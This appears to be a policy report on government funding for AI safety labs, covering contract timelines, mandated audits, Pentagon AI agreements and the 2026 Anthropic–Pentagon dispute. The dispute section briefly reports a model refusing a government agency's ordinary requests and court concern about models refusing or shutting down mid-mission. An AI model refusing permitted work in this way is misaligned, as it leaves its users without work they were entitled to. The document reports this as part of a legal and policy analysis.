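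If the missing programmes doubled the total to $100 million, that would pay for five Lab As, ten weeks of Lab B, or just under two days of Lab C. Research contracts can help support an evaluation group, but they cannot support a lab that trains frontier models. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumptions in the table.

### Eleven months from call to contract

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA's official call, shows why the money is also slow. DARPA had already chosen the topic when it published the call on 12 March 2025, so a lab that wanted to study deception in chatbots had nothing to offer.

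Bidders had to price the work without knowing its details, which makes a fixed price especially risky. DARPA said in its published answers to their questions that another team would supply some equipment for the attackers to practise on, but that "it wouldn’t hurt to budget some funding" for more. Details of the ground vehicles and drones would come after the programme started.

After choosing a proposal, the agency negotiates the price under federal rules and may ask for evidence of the costs. DARPA's award to the defence company BAE Systems is dated 1 February 2026, which is 326 days after the call for proposals. The contract is worth $3.9 million, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

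Under a typical cost-reimbursement contract, a company that wins an award works for a month, sends an invoice with a report on progress and spending, and waits about another month for payment. On that schedule, Lab A would receive its first payment in April, almost thirteen months after the call, having spent about $22 million in the meantime.

Under general US rules, a contractor can usually keep the patents on its inventions, while the government gets a free licence to use them. For software and data that a defence contract pays for entirely, the government normally gets unlimited rights, including the right to pass them on to others. Unlimited rights matter less to a nonprofit that meant to release its tools anyway than to a lab that hoped to sell them. Defence contracts can also require the contractor to get the agency's approval before publishing, unless both sides have agreed that the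 work is fundamental research.

British grants are only somewhat faster. The Alignment Project took seven months from launch to its announcement of winners. The Challenge Fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (2025) listed a start date eight months later, on 1 April 2026. A lab planning next year's budget should therefore include only proposals it has already submitted, and discount most of them.

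Some agencies make applying less work. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) is a call that stays open for a year. A lab sends in a short abstract and writes a full proposal only if DARPA invites one. The call covers computing research in general, so a lab would have to persuade DARPA to fund safety work under it.

### Audits that developers must buy

A legislature can create demand for safety work without spending much public money by making developers pay for independent audits. Illinois's SB 315 would require these audits from 2028, and California's auditor registry would help developers find auditors. Audit fees are commercial income, but they are steadier than most because a developer can't legally cancel required audits in a bad year.

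The revenue from legally required audits would depend on how many developers the law covers and how deep the audits go. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year, the market would be worth $20 million a year, enough to fund one Lab A. Safety groups would have to share it with consultancies, which already compete with them for public contracts. Deloitte is one of NIST's five contractors for chemical and biological tests, and Technopolis Group won work on the EU's lot for social harms.

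Labs B and C would probably get none of it. A developer has good reason not to show its unreleased model to a rival that trains models, and a rival's verdict deserves little trust.

Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. An auditor who gives a client a failing report may lose that client and others who hear about it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured the effect of this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers and the state regulator changed the system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were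 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

An AI audit is harder to check than an audit of smokestack emissions, because experts still disagree about what to measure. But a second team can rerun many tests on the same model. A state could copy the other two changes directly by collecting fees from developers and assigning auditors itself. A registry alone can keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer may still pick the most lenient one listed.

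Independence also costs the auditor money. US law bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. If the same rule applied to AI audits, a lab that audited a developer would have to give up its other paid work for that developer. For an evaluation group with only three or four possible corporate clients, the lost income could cancel out the audit fees.

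### Who picks the questions

Government contracts concentrate on what worries governments, above all weapons, cyberattacks and foreign competitors. The 2027 request for CAISI mentions chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and frontier models from China. It also includes $5 million to study and publish evaluations of frontier models while promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". A lab that depended on such contracts would gradually shift its research towards these topics.

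The counterargument is that agencies often ask good questions. One lot of the EU's tender covers loss of control, which is close to what worries many safety researchers most. A threshold that the AI Office uses to enforce the law could also influence developers more than a better one that appears only in an academic paper. An agency may also want to use research that a lab has already chosen to do. SecureBio, a nonprofit, built a test of models' knowledge of virology, and SecureBio (2026) says it will now adapt that and other existing tests for the Commission.

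The form of payment also affects a lab's research direction. The Alignment Project let researchers propose their own ideas, and its winners include economists who study incentive design and physicists who want to make AI training more predictable, a combination no agency would have written into a specification. A contract for fixed tests gives a lab much less freedom to choose its research, so it is a bigger risk to the lab's direction even when it pays better.

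The strongest reason for caution is secrecy. In its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, the European Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. This makes sense for enforcement, because a developer could train its model to pass a public test, but it also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes in the tests.

CAISI's case is more troubling. In its budget request, NIST measures the centre's success by the number of evaluation reports it publishes, and promises eight in 2027 with the extra money, compared with four without it. In a letter of 26 June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If this is true, a lab could win a contract to help inform the public and end up writing only for a handful of officials, even though the contract's terms were the same.

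## Selling AI models to the US government, 2024 to 2026

US agencies buy far more AI than AI safety research. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Each ceiling equals about four years of spending across the published market for outside safety research. But the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million each to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each commitment would run Lab A for five weeks.

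### How the labs got in

The labs first reached classified users through companies that already had access. In November 2024 intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through Palantir, a data analytics company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Anthropic's own Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that can analyse Top Secret documents. Microsoft played a similar role for OpenAI. The government approved Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models for the highest level of classified work months before OpenAI won its own agreement, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

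The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the 2025 agreements. CDAO (2025) said the four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks instead of only answering questions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reports that OpenAI and xAI used their awards to launch government sales units.

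On 27 February 2026 OpenAI reached another agreement with the Pentagon, for its classified network. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was willing to let the company build its own "safety stack", or layers of safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not drop two limits on military use. The Pentagon then signed infrastructure deals with seven other companies, according to Nolan's article *The Pentagon Skipped Anthropic. Seven Other AI Companies Got the Contracts*, published on a little-known AI news site.

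### How a prototype agreement works

The four 2025 awards are prototype other transaction agreements, so called because they are neither standard contracts nor grants. GAO, Congress's audit office, explains the rules in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for research at DARPA, and later extended them to the whole Pentagon and to prototypes and production. They fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so the two sides can write most of the terms.

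An agreement goes through five steps:

1. The project has to qualify. It does so if a nonprofit research institution or a "nontraditional" contractor takes part, if all the significant participants are small or nontraditional firms, if industry shares the cost, or if a senior official approves it for exceptional reasons. Nontraditional contractors are firms that don't typically work for the government, although Microsoft counts as one.
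2. Companies usually compete. The Pentagon can choose how to run the contest. One Space Force team used oral presentations, which cut two to three months from a selection that officials had expected to take five.
3. The Pentagon and the winner negotiate terms, including who owns the inventions and what accounts the company must keep.
4. The company does the work. A "fixed amount" agreement, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, works much like a fixed-price contract, normally with payments at agreed milestones.
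5. If the prototype succeeds and the company won it in a competition, the Pentagon may order production from that company without a new contest.

A nonprofit safety lab could qualify at the first step, and would probably not have to build the accounting system that a cost-reimbursement contract requires. But it would have no standard terms to fall back on, so it would have to negotiate any right to publish with a customer that has more lawyers.

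Prototype agreements attract companies mainly because they can lead to production without a new competition, but often they don't. GAO reviewed 18 weapon programmes that began with prototype agreements and found that only two planned to go into production without a new competition. Ten had moved to standard contracts or planned to, with more development and testing first, partly because standard contracts give officials a better view of costs. The Army cancelled another programme, a long-range howitzer, because the gun couldn't withstand repeated firing. Software programmes may have a better chance of avoiding a new competition. Officials on one of the two programmes that planned to do so said the approach suited it because it was small and mostly software.

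Nobody knows what share of prototypes lead to production. The Pentagon obligated over $16 billion on prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, but it doesn't reliably track which ones led to standard production contracts. It listed 48 such contracts in one report to Congress, but GAO found that only seven of them were standard production contracts.

### The $200 million and the $2 million

*Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), values OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000 and states that the department is obligating $1,999,998.

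Nine months later, on 31 March 2026, the department had still obligated only $2.0 million, according to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal spending records. It had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The $200 million appears in the record only in a quotation from the original announcement.

Anthropic's record on HigherGov shows the same $1,999,998, though the record dates from August 2025, a month after the award. Such gaps between a contract's ceiling and the money obligated are common in military purchasing. On the day the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it announced an aircraft electronics contract with a ceiling of $2.18 billion, for which it obligated $8.8 million. The table compares these with other federal agreements.

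| Agreement | Ceiling or announced value | Obligated | Share obligated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's prototype agreement | $200 million | $2.0 million by March 2026 | 1% |
| Anthropic's prototype agreement | $200 million | $2.0 million by August 2025 | 1% |
| Electronics for T-6A training aircraft | $2.18 billion | $8.8 million at award | 0.4% |
| Microsoft's augmented-reality headset for soldiers | $21.9 billion at first | $1.4 billion by April 2025 | 6% |
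| OpenAI's training agreement with US Cyber Command | $3.5 million | $3.5 million at award | 100% |

A successful prototype and a production agreement do not guarantee revenue. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion, to produce its headset, but reduced the programme after the headset ran into technical problems. A lab that had ordered computers in expectation of that revenue could have gone bankrupt.

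The Cyber Command agreement drew much less attention than the $200 million award, but the government immediately committed more money to it, according to HigherGov. It also shows that the Pentagon's spending on OpenAI's models isn't limited to the company's main agreement, since agencies can buy through separate agreements or contractors.

If the Pentagon did spend a contract's full ceiling over two years, the lab would receive $100 million a year. That is about 0.6% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing, at its rate for the first half of 2026. It is also a fifth of Lab B's budget and five times Lab A's present budget. If Lab A hired enough people to use the money, it would depend on the Pentagon for most of its income.

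The obligated $2 million would pay for about an hour of Anthropic's computing.

### Almost free for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies could get the same companies' models for almost nothing. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, offered Claude to all three branches for $1 through its OneGov programme (GSA, 2025). The offer lasted until 10 August 2026, according to Carahsoft, the reseller. xAI charged 42 cents for its model Grok, according to Sacra's *xAI Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal*.

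At those prices the labs were subsidising the government. They paid for the computing behind every query, so their losses grew as civil servants used the product more.

GSA described the offers as a chance for agencies to try AI before committing to a purchase. In September 2026 it announced the first of a second round of deals, with prices that depend on use. GSA says a 27-month agreement with OpenAI gives agencies 50% off with no minimum order. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company is waiving its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and extending the offer to state, local and tribal governments. More than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. If agencies paid the usual fee for each of them, OpenAI would receive $180 million a year, almost as much as the total ceiling on its Pentagon contract.

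Selling usage at half price could still make money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving paying customers for each dollar of revenue. If OpenAI's costs are similar, serving the government at half price would cost about 30 cents per dollar received, leaving 70 cents for sales staff, support and research. But with no minimum order, an agency can stop using the service the day its budget runs out, so a bank is unlikely to lend much against that revenue.

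GSA says OneGov's AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion. If GSA calculated the savings by comparing discounted prices with normal ones, the figure overstates the revenue suppliers gave up, because many agencies that took Claude for $1 would not have bought it at full price.

### How much of a lab's revenue comes from government

Anthropic disclosed unusually detailed figures in its lawsuit over the federal ban. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court in March 2026 that the company had expected more than $500 million of annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of continuing subscriptions and contracts. The company expected to lose over $150 million immediately on existing and expected Pentagon contracts.

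Anthropic's total run rate was about $14 billion in February and $47 billion by June, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Half a billion dollars is 3.6% of the first figure and 1.1% of the second. These shares are probably too high, because they compare revenue Anthropic hoped to reach during the year with revenue it was already earning. Anthropic also had a reason to choose an optimistic forecast, since it was trying to show the court how much the ban would hurt it. In its later prospectus, Anthropic put government contracts at under 2% of revenue.

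OpenAI's Pentagon contract would also have added little to its revenue, even at the full ceiling. The company had annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense, so $100 million a year would have been a 1% increase. All four contract ceilings totalled $800 million, while OpenAI alone had raised $40 billion from investors that March.

The federal government as a whole spends much more on AI, but still too little to support a frontier lab. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, counted 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 in a commercial database with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts and could spend up to $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9% of the potential spending.

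The obligated money averages about $2.8 billion a year, which could pay for 14% of Lab C if one lab received all of it. But most of it goes elsewhere. OpenAI's and Anthropic's prototype agreements together account for about $4 million, less than a thousandth of all the money obligated.

A search for two terms gives only a rough count, because it includes the full value of a contract that mentions AI in passing and misses a contract for "data analysis" that relies on Claude. The study's breakdown by industry accounts for under $400 million of newly obligated money, yet the study describes those industries as 98% of federal AI spending. Many contracts had no industry code yet, so it is hard to tell what most of the $7.2 billion bought.

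The half a billion dollars in Anthropic's forecast would be 18% of the government's yearly AI spending as counted by the study, which seems implausible for a company whose best-known federal agreement had obligated $2 million. The most likely explanation is that the forecast includes sales through contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that some of Anthropic's customers use Claude in products and services they sell to the government, and a federal record would normally name the contractor. The forecast may also include state governments and sales that Anthropic never made. A lab estimating its market should therefore ask contractors what they would pay, as well as look up what agencies have spent.

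### Why accept so little?

The labs mainly hope to sell the government more later. Anthropic's recurring public-sector revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026, and the company projected that it would reach several billion dollars within five years. Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that lasting exclusion from government work would cost the company tens of billions in direct and indirect contracts. They may be right, but one good month is a weak basis for a five-year forecast. Sales of $5 billion a year would equal a quarter of Lab C's present budget.

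A small contract also helps a lab qualify for larger ones. Anthropic had to pass separate reviews before it could support classified projects and before agencies could use Claude for their most sensitive unclassified work. A competitor that starts later has to pass the same reviews. Under its Pentagon agreement, Anthropic also planned to build prototypes and adapt them using the department's data, which no civilian customer could have provided.

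For a safety lab, the most important reason to sell to the government is influence. A supplier can write limits into its terms of use and explain to military officers where its model is unreliable. For about the first six months that the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon appeared not to object. That was real influence, but it ended when the department began insisting on "all lawful uses". The limits might have lasted longer if the Pentagon had had no other suppliers, but it had signed with three of Anthropic's competitors within a month of one another.

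Some labs also consider military work worthwhile in itself. Anthropic argued that democracies need to keep their technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse. A lab that agrees can count the work as part of its mission, but one that disagrees should accept a contract only if it is profitable.

### Does the money buy safety research?

Very little of the contracted work is safety research, judging by what the Pentagon and the companies have published. OpenAI's notice describes prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", which covers both combat and office work. CDAO's stated aim was to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Anthropic listed three kinds of work, one of which was to help defence experts "anticipate and mitigate potential adversarial uses of AI". That is useful, but it concerns misuse by adversaries and would not show whether a model was deceiving its developers.

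The labs' earlier agreements with NIST come closer to government funding for safety work. In August 2024, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to cooperate with the agency on research and testing, according to R&D World. But the agreements were meant to let government scientists study the companies' models, rather than to pay for the companies' own safety work.

Military work might improve safety indirectly. A general who relies on a model to summarise intelligence wants it to be accurate and follow instructions, and some of the methods that achieve this could make other models safer too. But a customer pays for a model that works well enough for its own purposes, and has no particular reason to pay for research into failures that might appear only in a much more capable model.

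The lab could also use its profits from government sales to fund safety research. The half a billion dollars Anthropic expected from these sales was about the size of Lab B's yearly budget, and most of it would have remained after the cost of serving the customers. But Anthropic could make those sales only because it had already spent billions of dollars developing Claude for other customers. A new lab that wanted to fund itself through government sales would first need investors or commercial customers to pay for a frontier model.

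The Pentagon could fund safety research directly through other transaction agreements. One type covers basic, applied or advanced research and does not require a prototype. A safety lab would need to find an official who wanted the findings. It could then propose a study of when military AI agents exceed their instructions, ask for payment at each stage, and negotiate the right to publish its methods.

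## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the cost of refusing a government customer

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. The company survived easily, mainly because government contracts brought in under 2% of its revenue. A lab that depended on such contracts could have run out of money before either court issued a final judgment.

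### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

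Amodei supported the weapons ban because he thought Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, given what a mistake could do. He supported the surveillance ban partly because AI makes it possible to monitor people in ways that legislators never considered, so a use can be lawful only because nobody thought to forbid it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, since it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

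On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

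Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California case that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. The government did not carry out the second threat, and it is unclear whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model. But turning down government money does not protect a lab from that kind of pressure, because the government could try to use the Act against any lab whose model it wanted.

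Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that rule would have stopped Google, which had its own Pentagon agreement, from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on.

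Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the model. A lab with contracts at ten federal agencies should therefore count them as one payer when it works out how dependent it is.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, called Anthropic hostile. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

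### Two statutes and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | Executive agencies generally |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | A person may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
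| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Final ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Congress passed the first law in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could give attackers a way into military systems. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, explain in writing why no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. The exclusion covers only sensitive national security systems, and Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law he was relying on. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department accepted in court that the designation left Pentagon contractors free to use Claude for other customers.

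On 26 March Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the first law while the case continued. Her injunction restored the position of 27 February, before the president's order, but left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by lawful means (Lin, 2026). It did not affect the second designation, which the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend in April. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the court weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference in military supply during a war.

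In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that FASCSA requires no bad motive, without disputing Lin's view that the first law requires one or that Anthropic had none. The dispute centered on the words "otherwise manipulate", which Anthropic argued must imply malice because they follow "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the list. The majority disagreed and found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills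 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the same malice requirement into both laws.

The wording explains why the courts disagreed about the statutes, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The ban came the day after Amodei's statement, and Michael complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection between the speech and the designation. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

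Lin's explanation fits the wider ban better. A failed negotiation is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and perhaps to keep it out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but it does not explain an order that would stop contractors from buying Claude for their accounts departments. The D.C. Circuit was judging only the narrower designation, which a contract dispute explains more easily.

### The position in December 2026

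Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to such requests, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. By the start of December the court had apparently not decided, so the FASCSA designation still stood.

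It isn't clear how far the designation reaches. In October Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. Contractors whose agreements include the FASCSA clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to.

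This could affect safety labs that have never had a dispute with anyone. Suppose a lab wins a Pentagon contract to compare how models fail and wants to include Claude. It would need written permission, or it might have to leave one of the most capable models out of the study.

### Can a military rely on a supplier that may refuse?

A commander cannot plan an operation around software that might stop working halfway through. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this concern in the majority opinion, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and making missions fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions to one of their bans, but only if the military phoned for permission in real time. If that is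 accurate, it was a bad offer, because no officer should have to phone a company during an attack.

But the evidence that Claude would fail in this way is weak. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version first. An unexpected refusal would have to come from the model's training. Government lawyers replied that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to check them as it would check hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*). That is true of every lab's models, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than the others.

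The D.C. Circuit also relied on two incidents that Lin seems to have described more mildly. In one, Claude refused requests from a government agency. Lin's order describes such refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other, Anthropic allegedly objected to a military operation. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive talking with a software vendor had questioned the use of Claude, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

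A company that has declared some lawful uses off-limits may be more likely than its competitors to train its next model to refuse them. That seems a fair reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, goes further and argues that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. His argument supports excluding Claude from military systems, but it offers much less support for a ban at the Treasury.

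Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. According to MeriTalk, they argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also argued that the government was depriving itself of useful technology, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. The National Security Agency and NASA seem to have agreed that Mythos was useful, since both were reportedly deploying it by April, weeks after the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

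The officials' point about incentives matters more for safety. A lab that expects to be punished for a safeguard has a reason to keep it vague or never write it. Customers and researchers would then find it harder to tell what the lab refuses to do.

### What other labs accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic. In July it published principles under which its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, OpenAI kept Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and added the one on automated decisions.

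The Pentagon may have accepted this because OpenAI's limits forbid little that existing law and military policy allow, or because it cared less about the limits than about who decides whether a particular use breaks them. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the customer. The Pentagon might have accepted similar terms from Anthropic if the argument had stayed private, which would support Lin's reading of events.

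Less is known about the other labs. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its competitors had never raised such concerns. His January order covers all AI suppliers, so Google and xAI have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause in their newer contracts. A lab that wants to keep a limit should check who interprets a competitor's published list of banned uses before taking much reassurance from it.

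### What the refusal cost

In March Anthropic's executives told the court what they expected to lose. The table uses the list in The Standard.

| What was at risk | Claimed effect |
| --- | --- |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Immediate loss of over $150 million in annual recurring revenue |
| All expected public-sector business in 2026 | Over $500 million in annual recurring revenue could shrink or disappear |
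| Sales to defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | Loss of 50% to 100% |
| One partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | Loss of over $100 million in expected sales |
| Deals with financial institutions | Disruption to negotiations worth about $180 million |
| Two other commercial customers | One paused a $15 million contract; the other cut a $10 million contract to $5 million |
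| The whole business in 2026 | Loss of "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some losses twice. The executives also made these forecasts while seeking an injunction. Lin's order took effect about five weeks after the ban and stopped much of the damage they had predicted. Even so, the harm spread well beyond the government. A fintech company with no obvious connection to the military halved its contract over what it called the "situation" with the Pentagon.

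Anthropic's annual revenue run rate rose from about $14 billion in February to about $81 billion at the end of October. At the October rate, the company earned the equivalent of the $150 million in a little over half a day and the $500 million in about two days. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion of lost revenue, the loss would equal 9% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year, which would have been painful but bearable.

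It is unclear from these figures how much faster Anthropic might have grown without the dispute. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026) and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Investors who had read those warnings still bought $81.3 billion of its shares in November (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

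A lab that earns little of its revenue from the government loses little if the government stops buying, but it is still exposed to the government as a regulator. The government provides 2% of Anthropic's income, yet in June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of the company's newest and best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions.

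### The same loss at 60 percent

If governments had provided 60% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, losing them would have cut that revenue from $16.3 billion to $6.5 billion, less than its $8.95 billion computing bill. Much of that bill was for training and research, so the savings from no longer serving government queries would not have closed the gap. Anthropic would have needed new investors while the president was calling it a threat to American lives.

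The same calculation for Lab A shows how quickly dependence on government revenue becomes dangerous. The table assumes that Lab A earns and spends $20 million a year, loses all its government revenue at once, and has a $5.9 million reserve, the amount that would have prevented the missed payroll described earlier.

| Government share of revenue | Yearly loss | Staff that money would pay for, out of 45 | How long the reserve lasts without cuts |
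| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $0.4 million | 1 | Nearly 15 years |
| 20% | $4 million | 14 | 18 months |
| 60% | $12 million | 42 | 6 months |

If the 60% lab had lost its contracts on 27 February 2026, it would have run out of money in late August, within days of Lin's judgment. An early injunction might not have saved it, since Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. To last until late November, when the rehearing request was still pending, the lab would have needed $9 million plus legal fees.

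The lab could make its money last by cutting costs, but to operate on the remaining $8 million a year, it would have to give up all its computing and dismiss half its staff. It might also lose some of its other customers. If defence contractors provided a quarter of the remaining revenue and half of them left, as in Anthropic's milder forecast, the lab would have $7 million a year.

A lab in that position would probably never refuse. Its managers would do this calculation in January, while the talks were still friendly, and accept the clause. There would be no ultimatum or lawsuit, and people outside the lab might never learn that it had given up a limit.

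## Research firms that lived on government contracts: BBN and SRI

A lab that gets most of its revenue from governments may be unable to refuse them, but it can last for decades. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, has studied AI since the 1960s and still gets most of its revenue from the US government. BBN, a Massachusetts company, built the switching computers for the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, and did research on speech and language for half a century. Neither was a safety lab, but both had to find their own customers, unlike the federally funded research centres that agencies sponsor. A new safety lab would also have to find its own customers.

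### Where the money in a contract goes

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, a research firm bills for direct costs, indirect costs and a fee. Direct costs belong to one project, such as its researchers' salaries and computing. Indirect costs, or overhead, serve the whole firm and include rent, accountants and the time people spend writing proposals. The firm divides its indirect costs by its direct costs to get an overhead rate, which it applies to every project. Large firms use several rates for different kinds of cost. For research under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, US law caps the fee at 15% of the estimated cost, and firms usually accept less.

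Suppose a firm does contract work that costs $200 million a year and earns a 7% fee.

| Part of the bill | Million dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Direct costs | 100 |
| Ordinary overhead | 94 |
| Research the firm chooses for itself | 6 |
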